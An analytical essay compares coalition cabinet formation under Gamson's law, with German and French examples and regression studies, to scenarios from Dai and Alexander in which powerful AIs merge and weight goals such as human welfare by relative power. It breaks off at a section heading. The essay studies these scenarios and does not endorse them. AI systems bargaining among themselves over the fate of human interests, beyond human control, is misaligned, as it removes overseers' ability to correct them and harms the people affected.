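# Gamson's law as evidence on how merging AIs would weight a minor party's goals

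## Coalition cabinets and merging AIs

When no party wins a majority in a parliament, two or more parties often govern together and divide the ministries among themselves. Gamson's law is the finding that they do this roughly in proportion to size, so a party that brings a third of the coalition's seats gets about a third of the ministries, though small parties usually get somewhat more than their share. Political scientists have studied this pattern for more than fifty years. Some writers expect powerful AIs with different goals to make a similar bargain, merging into a single system that weights each side's goals according to that side's power. If the two bargains are similar enough, the record of cabinets is indirect evidence about how much weight a weak side's goals, which might include concern for human beings, would get.

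### Germany's cabinet of May 2025

Germany held an early election on 23 February 2025 for the Bundestag, its 630-seat federal parliament. The Federal Returning Officer, in *2025 Bundestag election* (2025), announced 164 seats for the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), 120 for the Social Democratic Party (SPD) and 44 for the Christian Social Union (CSU), the CDU's Bavarian sister party. A government of these three parties, led by Friedrich Merz of the CDU, took office on 6 May. The federal government's brochure, Bundesregierung (2026), lists 17 ministers besides the chancellor: seven from the CDU, seven from the SPD and three from the CSU.

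Two fractions let us compare a party's seats with its cabinet posts. Its seat share is its seats divided by the 328 seats that the governing parties hold together, excluding the other 302 seats in the house. Its portfolio share is the number of ministries it holds (usually called its "portfolios") divided by the total number in the cabinet.

| Party | Seats | Seat share | Ministries | Portfolio share | Difference in points |
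|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 164 | 50.0% | 7 | 41.2% | −8.8 |
| SPD | 120 | 36.6% | 7 | 41.2% | +4.6 |
| CSU | 44 | 13.4% | 3 | 17.6% | +4.2 |

The match is loose. Strict proportion would give the CDU 8.5 ministries, the SPD 6.2 and the CSU 2.3, so the CDU got one and a half fewer than its share and both partners got more. Some of this is rounding. One ministry is almost 6% of a cabinet of 17, so the CSU, with 13.4% of the seats, could have had two ministries (11.8%) or three (17.6%), and it got three. The extra 4.2 points are its small-party bonus, the amount by which a small party's share of ministries exceeds its share of seats.

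The result also depends on how parties and posts are counted. If the chancellorship is included as an eighteenth post, the CDU has 44.4% of the posts, the SPD 38.9% and the CSU 16.7%, which brings all three closer to proportion. The CDU and CSU also sit in the Bundestag as one group of 208 members. If they are counted as one party, they have 63.4% of the coalition's seats and 58.8% of its ministries, and the SPD becomes the smaller partner with more than its proportional share. The number of posts also varies between governments. The Bundestag's handbook, *Bundesministerien* (2026), lists 19 federal ministers at the start of the 1990 term and 13 between 2002 and 2005. A single cabinet can therefore only illustrate the law, which has to be tested on hundreds of cabinets.

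### How a coalition forms and what a ministry is worth

A German chancellor needs the votes of a majority of all members of the Bundestag (Euronews 2025). That was 316 of 630 for Merz, whose coalition had twelve more seats than it needed. The formateur is the party that leads the attempt to form a government and proposes its terms, in this case the CDU. According to OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, German negotiators usually spend several weeks settling the main points of contention and write the result into an agreement for the full term. They publish the agreement, and outsiders later use it to check what the government has done.

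The coalition agreement that Germany's CDU, CSU and SPD presented on 9 April 2025 included the division of cabinet posts, with seven ministries for the CDU, seven for the SPD and three for the CSU, according to LaPresse's *Germany in the new government seven ministries to CDU and SPD* (2025). The CDU and CSU named their ministers at the end of April, and the SPD named its ministers on 5 May, the day the party leaders signed the agreement, as the news agency dpa reported in *CDU/CSU and SPD are presenting their cabinet* (2025).

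Seats are only one way to measure what a party brings to coalition talks. Another is bargaining weight, which measures a party's power by the majorities it can complete. A party is pivotal if its votes turn a losing combination of parties into a majority, and all three parties in this coalition were pivotal. The CSU had just 44 seats, but without them the CDU and SPD would have had 284 and no majority. The two measures can differ widely. The Greens won 85 seats, nearly twice as many as the CSU, but the CDU, the CSU and the Greens together had only 293. On the numbers alone, the only party that could have replaced the SPD without further help was the right-wing Alternative for Germany, with 152. The Greens got no ministry. Gamson's law describes how governing parties divide the ministries, but it doesn't predict which parties will govern.

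Parties care how many ministries they get because a minister runs a department and prepares the laws in its field. *Refining Gamson* (Martin and Vanberg, 2026) says that the number of ministries a party controls shapes its influence over the legislative agenda and the resulting policies. In a set of questions and answers on the coalition agreement, the SPD told its members that the building ministry would get urgently needed housing built faster and that the labour ministry would work for fair pay and a stable pension. The party was trying to sell the deal to its members, so this is better evidence of what parties want from ministries than of what ministries deliver.

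Ministries also differ in value. dpa called Lars Klingbeil, the SPD's finance minister, the most influential member of the cabinet after the chancellor, but the table above gives his post the same weight as the CSU's ministry of agriculture. Political scientists therefore ask experts to rate how much each ministry is worth to the parties, which they call portfolio salience. A party can get less than its proportional share when ministries are simply counted but more when they are weighted by salience, or the reverse.

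### What Gamson conjectured

The law is named after William Gamson, an American sociologist who published a theory of coalitions in 1961. His hypothesis, which did not start from cabinet data, was that anyone who joins a coalition will expect the others to demand a share of the reward proportional to the resources they contribute. In Germany, the CDU would go into the talks expecting the SPD, with 120 of 328 seats, to ask for a little over a third of whatever there was to divide.

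In that hypothesis, "resources" could mean seats, votes, money or soldiers, and "reward" could mean anything that a group wins together and then has to share. In 1973, Eric Browne and Mark Franklin carried out what Martin and Vanberg describe as the first systematic test on real coalitions, with parliamentary seats as the resource and ministries as the reward. The fit was close enough that political scientists began to speak of a law. They meant a recurring regularity, and Martin and Vanberg find the link between seats and ministries weaker than earlier studies reported.

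Whether Gamson's law applies beyond parliaments depends on why it holds. Gamson explained proportional division by what people expect of each other, but the cabinet data show only the outcome, which several causes could produce. Politicians may divide posts in proportion because everyone at the table expects it and a demand for more would look greedy. In that case, the pattern rests on a shared human convention, and negotiators who lack the convention might divide things quite differently. If the pattern instead comes from the structure of the bargaining, it is more likely to appear wherever that structure does.

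### The proposal that AIs would merge

The AI side of the comparison begins with Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short post to SL4, a mailing list about the future of AI. Dai starts with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these costs but adds agency costs, the losses that arise when a company's managers do not quite pursue its owners' aims.

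Dai argues that two AIs face the same choice, and that merging looks much better for them. They could build a third AI whose goal combines theirs, then hand over all their information and physical assets to it. Each would have to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal, which Dai thinks is much easier than verifying what program an existing AI is running. Because the new AI would have the agreed goal, there would be no agency costs. If Dai is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one is left.

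The combined goal has a simple form. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Dai has the successor maximise a weighted average of the two original functions:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

Here U is the merged utility function, and each weight w multiplies one party's utility. If the first function has a weight of 0.9, the successor will give up a good deal of what the second AI wanted for a modest gain in what the first wanted.

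Dai notes that the argument treats an AI as an optimiser, a view he had disputed elsewhere. He suggests only that the argument may hold for whatever goals remain once an AI has dealt with those that do not fit that description. Minds that cannot merge could instead rewrite themselves to share one utility function, with a trusted third party verifying the change. That process might stall at two blocs, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. Dai refers to an "agreed upon" utility function but does not discuss what weights the two sides would agree on.

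In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander describes how two AIs might merge and weight their goals. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, quotes the passage under the heading "values handshakes". Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks. If the two fought, the war would use up resources that could have become paperclips, the winner might be too weak to fend off a third party, and the loser might destroy everything before it was defeated. Both can also predict who would win. If they agree that the paperclip AI has a 60% chance, Alexander has them rewrite themselves into one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. They could also split the universe by treaty, but a merged system can use each resource for whatever it makes best and deal with outsiders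 as a single agent.

The 60% and 40% are power shares, meaning each AI's fraction of the merger's total power. They also fix the disagreement point, which is what each side would get without a deal. Here, that is a gamble on a destructive war at those odds. Alexander gives no argument for turning power shares into weights. He writes only that the mix follows the parties' strength, "or chance of military victory, or whatever". He also does not define a 60-40 mix, and a successor that puts a weight of 0.4 on thumbtacks need not produce 40% thumbtacks. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, which Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed* interprets as a way of keeping some deniability. The post is best read as a sketch of what a deal could look like.

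Evidence from cabinets could help fill this gap. If power share replaces seat share and weight replaces portfolio share, Alexander's 60-40 successor fits Gamson's law exactly. A small-party bonus would then be a weight larger than the party's power share. An AI with 13.4% of the power, equal to the CSU's seat share, would get a weight of about 0.13 under strict proportion and about 0.18 if it did as well as the CSU.

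These last figures assume that merging AIs would divide influence as parties in a coalition cabinet do, an analogy that neither Dai nor Alexander draws. Dai compares AIs with corporations, and Alexander's alternatives to a merger are war and a peace treaty. Martin and Vanberg study parliamentary governments. Political scientists have measured seats and ministries, but nobody has measured an AI's share of power in a merger or the weight its goals received.

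The two bargains also differ in whether a party can leave. Coalition parties continue to exist, and their coalition can break up. According to the Bundestag handbook, the government before Merz's broke up on 6 November 2024, and three ministers from the Free Democrats, its smallest party, were dismissed. In Dai's merger, the original AIs have handed over everything they own, so an AI that regrets the terms has no resources left to leave with.

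### Two meanings of a minor party's goals

Concern for humans could be a minor goal in a merger for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse.

In the first case, a weak AI cares a great deal about humans. It has, for example, 5% of the power, while a paperclip AI has 57% and a thumbtack AI has 38%. Its position is like the CSU's. If weights follow power, human welfare gets a weight of 0.05 in the merged utility function, or more with a small-party bonus. Human welfare could also get no weight, because the two strong AIs hold 95% of the power and might merge without the third.

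In the second case there is no weak AI. One strong AI puts 95% of its utility function on paperclips, the other puts 95% on thumbtacks, and each puts the remaining 5% on human welfare. If they merge with power shares of 60% and 40%, human welfare gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. It gets the same weight under a 90-10 split, or any other, because the two AIs have nothing to bargain over on this point. This assumes that both utility functions use the same scale and mean the same thing by human welfare.

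Strict proportion gives 5% in both cases, but the figure depends on how the parties treat a weak partner only in the first. Cabinet data record that treatment, so they bear directly only on the first case. A goal that all the governing parties hold, even mildly, does not show up in a count of ministries. For example, the CDU, CSU and SPD made economic growth one of the main priorities of their coalition agreement, according to OSW, and no party had to win a ministry from the others to get it included.

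## How closely ministries follow seats

To test Gamson's law on many cabinets at once, political scientists mark each governing party as a point on a graph, with its seat share along the bottom and its portfolio share up the side. They then fit the straight line that runs closest to the points:

portfolio share = a + b × seat share

The intercept, a, is the portfolio share the line predicts for a party with almost no seats. The slope, b, is the number of points by which the predicted portfolio share rises with each extra point of seat share. Strict proportionality requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so that a party with 10% of the seats gets 10% of the ministries and a party with 60% gets 60%. If the intercept were 0.05 and the slope 0.85, the party with 10% of the seats would get 13.5% of the ministries and the party with 60% would get 56%. A third number, R-squared, measures how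 tightly the points cluster around the line. It is 1 if every point lies exactly on the line and 0 if the line predicts portfolio shares no better than their average does.

### The cabinet studies from 1973 to 2006

Browne and Franklin (1973), in *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the law on cabinets in 13 countries. They began with 358 cases and removed 32 in which ministries had gone to individuals who belonged to no party's delegation. They also removed two parties that had lent a coalition their votes during a crisis but refused office. That left 324 parties in 114 coalitions between 1945 and 1969, according to Schofield and Laver (1983), in *Bargaining Theory and Portfolio Payoffs in European Coalition Governments 1945-1983*, who also give the resulting equation:

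seat share = −0.01 + 1.07 × portfolio share, with an R-squared of 0.855

Unlike the equation above, this one estimates a party's seats from its ministries, so a slope above 1 means that large parties receive less than their proportional share of ministries. Browne and Franklin calculate that the largest parties contribute about 6% more seats than they receive ministries, while the smallest contribute about 1% fewer. Slightly more parties lost from this bias (166) than gained (155).

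How close to proportional the result looks depends on whether the regression estimates seats from ministries or ministries from seats. With a single explanatory variable, the slopes in the two directions multiply to R-squared. The 1973 data have an R-squared of 0.855 and a slope of 1.07 when seats are estimated from ministries, which implies a slope of 0.855 / 1.07, or 0.80, when ministries are estimated from seats. *Party Size and Portfolio Payoffs* (Bäck, Persson and Meier, 2009) describes the 1973 finding as almost perfect proportionality. That description fits the slope of 1.07 better than the slope of 0.80, although both come from the same data.

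Browne and Franklin also found that the bias depends on the number of parties in the coalition. In two-party coalitions, the equation becomes seat share = −0.05 + 1.12 × portfolio share, and a party with less than about 40% of the coalition's seats tends to get more than its share of ministries. In coalitions of many parties, small parties tend to get less than their share.

Schofield and Laver extended the data to 1983, covering 134 coalition governments and 406 cases in 12 countries. A single cabinet could stray far from proportion. In Belgium in November 1958, the Christian Social Party had 104 of the coalition's 125 seats but got 13 of the 19 ministries, three fewer than strict proportion would have given it. Its Liberal partner got the other six with only 21 seats. But in Finland in 1954, the Conservatives, a small partner with 24 of the coalition's 144 seats, got one of the 14 ministries,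 when proportion would have given them more than two. Gamson's rule was the best of three predictors in five of the 12 countries, mostly those where parliament was not split among many parties. Where parliament was split among many parties, a theory based on bargaining power did better.

Warwick and Druckman (2001), in *Portfolio Salience and the Proportionality of Payoffs in Coalition Governments*, described a conflict between cabinet data and formal theories of bargaining. The data gave strong evidence that parties' shares of ministries matched their shares of seats one-to-one, with perhaps a slight loss for the large parties that lead negotiations, but the theories suggested the opposite. In *The portfolio allocation paradox*, Warwick and Druckman (2006) called the law perhaps the strongest empirical finding in political science, though a puzzling one. Their regression of ministry share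 on seat share, using a simple count of ministries, had an intercept of 0.069, a slope of 0.793 and an R-squared of 0.89.

Martin and Vanberg get practically the same line from 910 parties in 308 governments in 16 parliamentary democracies, with an intercept of 0.068, a slope of 0.790 and an R-squared of 0.89. These are the conventional figures, usually rounded to 0.07, 0.80 and 0.90. On Martin and Vanberg's line, a party with 10% of the coalition's seats gets about 15% of the ministries, a party with 30% gets just over 30%, and a party with 60% gets 54%. Parties get more than their proportional share of ministries until they hold about 32% of the seats, and less beyond that.

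Even with an R-squared of 0.89, individual cabinets can deviate considerably from the line. In Martin and Vanberg's data, the variance around the line is 0.004, so the typical miss is about six percentage points, or one ministry in a cabinet of 17. The R-squared is also high partly because parties differ so much in size. Shares in Browne and Franklin's data run from 1% to 99%, and over such a range almost any rule that gives more ministries to bigger parties would fit a line quite well. The slope and the intercept are better evidence on whether the division is proportional.

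### Why ordinary regression misleads

Ordinary regression treats each party as a separate observation whose portfolio share could be any number. But the shares in a cabinet must add up to 100%, so if one party gains a ministry from a fixed total, another loses one. In a three-party cabinet, any two shares determine the third.

Most researchers who noticed this problem dropped one party from each government before fitting the line. Martin and Vanberg did so in their earlier work, reducing the number of parties from 910 to 602. This removes the redundant observation, but in a cabinet of three or more parties, the remaining ones still compete for the same ministries.

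The fitted line also predicts shares of ministries that often don't add up to 1. Under the conventional equation, the predicted shares for all the parties in a government sum to 0.790 plus 0.068 for each party. With three parties the total is 0.994, which is close to 1. With two it is 0.926, which leaves about 7% of the ministries unassigned, and with five it is 1.13, which assigns 13% more ministries than exist. Martin and Vanberg report that the predicted total falls below 0.95 in 46% of governments and exceeds 1.05 in another 31%.

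A straight line is also a problem near the ends of the scale, because a party's share of the ministries can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. The true relation between seats and ministries may therefore have to curve there. The conventional line, if extended to a party with no seats, would give it 6.8% of the ministries.

Election researchers met the same difficulty with vote shares, which also sum to one. They usually divided every party's share by the share of one fixed party, such as the British Conservatives, and analysed the ratios. That works if the same party runs in every district, but no party sits in every cabinet across 16 countries, and the number of governing parties also varies.

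### The log-ratio method on a three-party cabinet

Martin and Vanberg use a technique from mathematical geology, the isometric log-ratio transformation. It replaces the shares in each cabinet with comparisons between parties, called balances. A cabinet has one fewer balance than it has parties, so Germany's three-party cabinet of May 2025 has two.

The method orders the parties by size, from the CSU with 44 seats to the SPD with 120 and the CDU with 164. It then compares the smallest party with the typical size of the larger ones, measured by the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For the SPD and CDU this is √(120 × 164), or 140.3 seats, so the CSU has 44 / 140.3 = 0.314 times the typical size of its larger partners. The method then compares the two remaining parties, and the SPD has 120 / 164 = 0.732 times the seats of the CDU.

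The same comparisons for ministries give 3 / √(7 × 7) = 0.429 for the CSU and 7 / 7 = 1 for the SPD. These comparisons can use the numbers of seats and ministries instead of shares because the totals cancel.

The last step before the regression is to take the natural logarithm of each ratio. A ratio of 1, which means equal size, becomes 0. A party half as large as its partners and a party twice as large are equally far from 0, on opposite sides. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line can't predict an impossible value.

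| Comparison | Ratio in seats | Log | Ratio in ministries | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSU with SPD and CDU | 0.314 | −1.16 | 0.429 | −0.85 |
| SPD with CDU | 0.732 | −0.31 | 1 | 0 |

Martin and Vanberg make these comparisons for all 308 governments, which gives 602 balances, and regress the ministry logs on the seat logs. Strict proportionality again means an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, because the ministry ratio would then always equal the seat ratio. They estimate an intercept of −0.001, indistinguishable from zero, and a slope of 0.712, with a standard error of 0.024. A slope below 1 means that ministry ratios are closer to equality than seat ratios, so the small-party bonus now appears in the slope.

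The average slope turns the CSU's seat log of −1.16 into a predicted ministry log of −0.83, or 0.44 ministries for each CDU ministry. The actual ratio was 0.43, so the CSU did almost exactly as well as an average party in its position. The cabinet was unusual because the SPD got as many ministries as the CDU, when the predicted ratio was 0.80.

Predicted ratios can be converted back into shares that add up to 100%. Because the same slope shrinks every balance, this can be done by raising each party's seat count to the power 0.712 and dividing the ministries in proportion to the results, which are 37.8 for the CDU, 30.2 for the SPD and 14.8 for the CSU. The table shows how each method would divide the 17 ministries.

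| Party | Strict proportion | Ordinary regression | Log-ratio method | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU | 8.5 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 7 |
| SPD | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7 |
| CSU | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3 |

The two statistical methods agree here to within a fifth of a ministry, but they differ more in other cabinets. If one party in a two-party coalition has a third as many seats as the other, Martin and Vanberg calculate that it would on average get 0.46 times as many ministries, or 31% of the cabinet for 25% of the seats. The conventional line gives it 27%. But if the smaller party had only 1% of the coalition's seats, the conventional line would give it more, nearly 8% of the ministries compared with about 4% under the log-ratio method. Martin and Vanberg find that the conventional line gives the smallest parties too large a share.

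### From 5:4 to 4:3

Researchers often describe the conventional slope of 0.80 as a ratio of 5:4, meaning that a party with five more points of seat share gets about four more points of portfolio share. Martin and Vanberg describe their own result as roughly 4:3, because e^0.71 divided by e^1 is about 0.75. If a party's seats grow by a factor of 2.72 relative to its partners, its ministries grow by a factor of only 2.03, which is about three-quarters of 2.72.

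They present this conversion as an approximation. The older figure concerns percentage points and the newer one ratios, so the gap between 0.79 and 0.75 does not directly measure how much less proportional cabinets are than people thought. You can read the slope without the conversion. When a party's seats rise by 4% relative to its partners, its ministries rise by about 2.8%, which Martin and Vanberg round to 3%.

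Their case against ordinary regression rests partly on simulations. They generated artificial three-party governments with a known slope of 0.70 on the log-ratio scale, which they convert to 0.74, and checked whether each method could recover it. The log-ratio method did, but ordinary regression gave a slope of about 0.87 in cabinets where one party held 80% or more of the ministries. However, the artificial cabinets were generated from the log-ratio equation, so the simulations show that ordinary regression fails if real cabinets follow that equation, but not whether they do.

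The errors on real cabinets are better evidence for that. The conventional line predicts too many ministries for the parties that got few and too few for the parties that got many, as one would expect if a straight line were fitted to a curved relationship. Its sum of squared errors is 56% higher than the log-ratio model's. Part of that gap may arise because the log-ratio model also lets the slope vary from one government to the next.

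### How much governments differ

In 2020, Martin and Vanberg used ordinary regression on the same governments and found no sign that the link between seats and ministries varied from one government to another. They reject that conclusion using the log-ratio method. The slopes have an estimated variance of 0.017, or a standard deviation of 0.13. If the slopes are normally distributed, as the model assumes, about two-thirds of governments have a slope between 0.58 and 0.84. A party with a third of its partner's seats would get 0.53 times its partner's ministries at a slope of 0.58 and 0.40 times at a slope of 0.84.

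Martin and Vanberg also estimated a slope for each of the 308 governments and compared it with the conventional figure of 0.79. The slope is significantly lower for 148 governments, significantly higher for 17, and not significantly different for the other 143. Far more fall below than above mainly because 0.79 is higher than the new average. The counts also depend on the approximate conversion described above, and the individual slopes are rough. A two-party cabinet has only one balance, so its estimated slope relies heavily on the average of all the other governments.

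Whatever the exact count, some governments divide ministries nearly in proportion to seats and others are far from it, even within the same country. Martin says in Bocconi University's *A Bocconi study challenges the “law” governing the distribution of power* that Gamson "wasn't wrong" but had found a tendency that depends on context.

These estimates allow a first rough calculation for the weak AI described earlier, which has 5% of the power in a merger with two others that have 38% and 57%. If three coalition parties held seats in those proportions, the smallest would get about 9% of the ministries at the average slope, 7% at a slope of 0.84, and 12% at a slope of 0.58. If merging AIs divided weights as parties divide ministries, the weak AI's concern for humans would get a weight of about 0.09 instead of 0.05.

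### What the correlation can and cannot show

The cabinet studies rule out some ways of dividing ministries. Parties do not split the cabinet equally, since a party's share of ministries rises with its share of seats. Nor does the largest party regularly keep nearly everything, since its partners on average get more than their proportional share. The broad pattern has also held across different periods, samples and methods, so it is very unlikely to be an accident of the cabinets that Browne and Franklin studied.

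Researchers have proposed different reasons why parties divide posts this way. Browne and Frendreis, in *Allocating Coalition Payoffs by Conventional Norm*, examined 132 European coalition governments from 1945 to 1978 and concluded that a rule of proportionality governs the payoffs. Cox (2021), in *Nonunitary Parties, Government Formation, and Gamson's Law*, instead points to the structure of the negotiations. In his model, nobody has a built-in advantage, and everyone who could deprive the coalition of its majority must take part in the talks. Both accounts are meant to explain the same pattern, so finding another cabinet that fits the pattern does little to decide between them. Bäck and colleagues observed in 2009 that few researchers had asked what the mechanism was, and they looked for it by studying a small number of cases closely.

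Seat share is also correlated with other things that might determine how ministries are divided. A party with many seats can usually complete more majorities, so a regression on seats alone may attribute to seats an effect of bargaining weight. Browne and Franklin presented their explanation of the small-party bonus as tentative because they had inferred it from the data and had not tested it.

The variation between governments is a little more informative about causes. If a fixed national custom determined how parties divide ministries, governments in the same country should resemble each other closely. Martin and Vanberg find that they don't, and suggest that the circumstances of each negotiation matter more than a country's stable institutions. This is evidence against a rigid custom, but only weak evidence against a looser one in which parties start from proportional shares and then bargain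 over the last ministry or two.

Gamson's theory also predicted which coalitions would form. If partners expect rewards in proportion to their contributions, each does best in the smallest coalition that can still win, since its own seats are then a larger fraction of the total. Browne and Franklin cite a test of this prediction on their 13 democracies, in which the theory had only about a 2% chance of picking the coalition that actually formed. Parties may therefore divide ministries in proportion to seats even though Gamson's account of how they choose partners fails. They also care about policy, for example, and may prefer a larger coalition with partners they can agree with.

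All these figures describe parties that got into a government, and the log-ratio method as it stands can't include a party with no ministries, because zero has no logarithm. The 9% average calculated above for a party with 5% of the seats therefore can't be used as the expected share for a weak party that the others might leave out.

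## Why small parties get more than their seat share

If three merging AIs with 5%, 38% and 57% of the power divided weights as coalition parties divide ministries, the weakest would get a weight of about 0.09. Everything above 0.05 comes from the small-party bonus, and whether AIs would give a similar bonus depends on what causes it. If the only cause is that a ministry can't be split, there is no reason to expect a bonus when AIs agree on a number that can take any value. If large parties give extra ministries to partners they need, a weak AI might also be able to get extra weight in return for its cooperation.

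### Ministries come in whole numbers

For most parties, rounding to whole ministries should even out over many cabinets, because their shares are rounded down about as often as up. Very small parties are an exception. In a cabinet of 17 ministries, a party with 2% of the coalition's seats has a proportional share of about a third of a ministry, so it gets either none or one, which is nearly three times its share. A party that gets none usually doesn't count as a member of the government and is left out of the data, so the tiny parties that researchers observe are the ones that gained from rounding.

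One way to remove this effect is to compare each cabinet with the most proportional division into whole posts. *Portfolio Allocation in Parliamentary Governments* (Rasch, Forum and Bucur 2023), a draft covering 569 coalition governments in 30 democracies, does this with the Sainte-Laguë method, which several countries use to turn votes into parliamentary seats. The method divides each party's seats by 1, 3, 5 and so on, and gives each post in turn to the party with the highest remaining result.

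For the German cabinet of May 2025, the Sainte-Laguë method gives the CDU nine ministries, the SPD six and the CSU two. The last post goes to the CDU, whose quotient of 164 / 17 = 9.6 is slightly higher than the SPD's 120 / 13 = 9.2 and the CSU's 44 / 5 = 8.8. The parties agreed on seven, seven and three. The narrow margin for the last post could explain an extra ministry for either the SPD or the CSU, but not for both.

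Rounding also fails as a general explanation. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Gamson's Law* (Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason, 2013) describes a 2010 study in which Indridason found small parties' bonus in every country in his sample. He concluded that it could not be fully explained by the indivisibility of posts or by a minimum number of posts that a party would insist on before joining a coalition.

Parties too big to need rounding up also get the bonus. By Martin and Vanberg's log-ratio estimate, the smaller of two partners gets 31% of the ministries for 25% of the coalition's seats. In a cabinet of 17, that is an average of 5.3 posts, compared with 4.25 under strict proportion. Rounding can't add a whole ministry on average to a party of that size.

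### Do small parties get the lesser ministries?

If the largest party keeps the important ministries and gives its partners extra minor ones, small parties will have more ministries than their seat share predicts, but not a larger share of the ministries' total value.

Testing this requires a measure of portfolio salience, the value of each ministry to the parties. Warwick and Druckman used an expert survey, the Parties and Portfolios Survey, for 14 Western European countries. A party's weighted share is the sum of its ministries' ratings divided by the total for the cabinet. Suppose a party with 25% of the seats gets three of ten ministries, five points more than its seat share. If experts rate its three posts at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and all ten posts add up to 12, its weighted share is 2.7 / 12, or 22.5%, which is 2.5 points less than its seat share.

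In the real data, the ratings make much less difference. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason analysed 782 parties in Warwick and Druckman's data, with and without the ratings. The table applies the resulting equations to a junior partner with 10% of the seats and to a formateur with 60%.

| Measure | Intercept | Slope | Junior partner with 10% | Formateur with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count | 0.065 | 0.833 | 14.8% | 53.4% |
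| Weighted by salience | 0.055 | 0.816 | 13.7% | 56.3% |

When posts are weighted by expert ratings of their value, the junior partner's bonus falls from 4.8 points to 3.7. Small parties get somewhat less valuable ministries on these ratings, but they keep about three-quarters of the bonus. Weighting favors the formateur mainly because experts consistently rate the office of prime minister above every other post.

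Bucur (2016), in *In coalitions, parties tend to receive their proportional share of ministries*, however, found that the small-party bonus nearly disappeared in France when ministries were weighted by official rank. Bucur objects that expert ratings don't capture how a ministry's importance changes from one government to the next. When the French president appoints a government, the official act lists its members in order of rank, including those who head short-lived ministries. Bucur collected these lists for governments between 1959 and 2014 and converted the ranks into scores, trying several formulas. With these weights, the link between seats and ministries was almost exactly one-to-one.

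Bucur illustrates the result with the government that Jean-Marc Ayrault, a Socialist, formed in May 2012. The Greens brought 2% of the coalition's seats, which entitled them to one of the 35 posts. They got two, one ranked 7th and the other 31st. Bucur argues that the second post doubled the Greens' share of posts by number but added almost nothing to their share by importance.

The Greens' second post adds little value, but they still come out well ahead. Suppose the top post is worth 35 points, the next 34, and so on down to 1. The second post, ranked 31st, then adds only 0.8% of the cabinet's total value, but the two posts together make up 5.4%, slightly less than their 5.7% share by simple count. If a post's value is instead 1 divided by its rank, which favours the top posts much more, the Greens still have 4.2%. Bucur's own scores may differ from these simple versions. Under either version,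 the post ranked 7th is worth more than 2% by itself, so the other cabinets in the data must be the reason the bonus nearly disappears.

A more serious problem with the French ranking, which Bucur acknowledges, is that it comes out of the same negotiations as the ministries. A powerful politician may get a higher place in the list whatever the department. If large parties have more such politicians, their ministries will rank higher partly for that reason, and the weighted shares will look proportional even if the departments were not divided in proportion to their importance. Expert ratings don't have this problem, because the experts rate the ministry and not the person who got it.

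France is also an unusual test because the presidency, the largest prize in its politics, is not one of the ministries that Bucur counts. French leaders can also create new offices to give their partners more jobs, which the weighting rightly discounts. Bucur (2016), which introduced the measure, argues that it would work in other countries. Researchers could check this in Portugal and Romania, which also publish ranked lists. Until they do, one country's rankings are weaker evidence than ratings from 14 countries, and most of the bonus still needs an explanation.

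### Uncertain and complex negotiations

A small party may have more bargaining power than its size suggests. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason give the example of a parliament with three parties, two holding 45% of the seats each and one holding 10%. Any two can form a majority, so all three have equal bargaining power. If the small party joins one of the others, it has 18% of the coalition's seats but half of the bargaining power within it.

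In the data, a party gets nearly three extra percentage points of the ministries for every ten points by which its share of the coalition's bargaining power exceeds its seat share. But bargaining power doesn't account for the whole bonus. A junior partner whose share of bargaining power equals its seat share still gets about 4.8 points more than its proportional share of ministries.

Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason then ask when parties can use a strong bargaining position. Their answer relies on focal points, which are solutions people choose because they expect others to choose them. In Thomas Schelling's classic example, two people who must meet in New York but haven't arranged a place both go to the information desk at Grand Central Station. Proportional division may work the same way in coalition talks. When parties don't know what their partners would accept, or which other coalitions are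 possible, a party that holds out for more risks being left out, and proportional division lets them settle quickly. When everyone can see who needs whom, a party in a strong bargaining position can safely ask for more.

This predicts a smaller bonus in uncertain and complex negotiations. Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason treat talks right after an election as uncertain and talks between elections as less so, because by then the parties have worked together in parliament for some time. They measure complexity by how many parties share the bargaining power in parliament. This measure is 3 in the example of three equally powerful parties, and they call a negotiation complex if its measure is above the median of about 3.5. They split the 782 parties into four groups and fit a line to each. The last column applies those lines to a junior partner with 10% of the coalition's seats.

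| Negotiation | Parties | Intercept | Slope | Predicted ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, between elections | 138 | 0.100 | 0.764 | 17.6% |
| Simple, after an election | 188 | 0.096 | 0.806 | 17.7% |
| Complex, between elections | 214 | 0.052 | 0.834 | 13.5% |
| Complex, after an election | 242 | 0.048 | 0.864 | 13.4% |

The slopes move towards 1 and the intercepts towards 0, as the theory predicts. Weighting by salience gives the same pattern, with the intercept falling from 0.090 to 0.034. For the small party, though, almost all of the change comes from complexity, and an election just before the talks makes practically no difference to its predicted share.

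Some of the effect of complexity may be arithmetic. For predicted shares to add up to 100% at a slope of 0.80, the intercept has to be about 0.10 in a two-party cabinet and 0.05 in a four-party one. Coalitions probably include more parties when many parties in parliament share the bargaining power, and the intercept would then fall even if everyone negotiated the same way. This problem doesn't affect the slopes, but the differences between them are small and mostly not statistically significant. In another model that uses all the parties at once, both effects on the slope are significant at the 10% level for simple counts and at the 5% level for salience-weighted shares. This is modest support for the theory, and Falcó-Gimeno and Indridason call their evidence on uncertainty suggestive.

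Their results count against the simple account of Gamson's law in which parties divide ministries by a fixed norm. Under such a norm, the link between seats and ministries would be the same in every kind of negotiation. They also point out that a fairness norm would not explain why the opposition gets no ministries.

### The price of keeping a government in office

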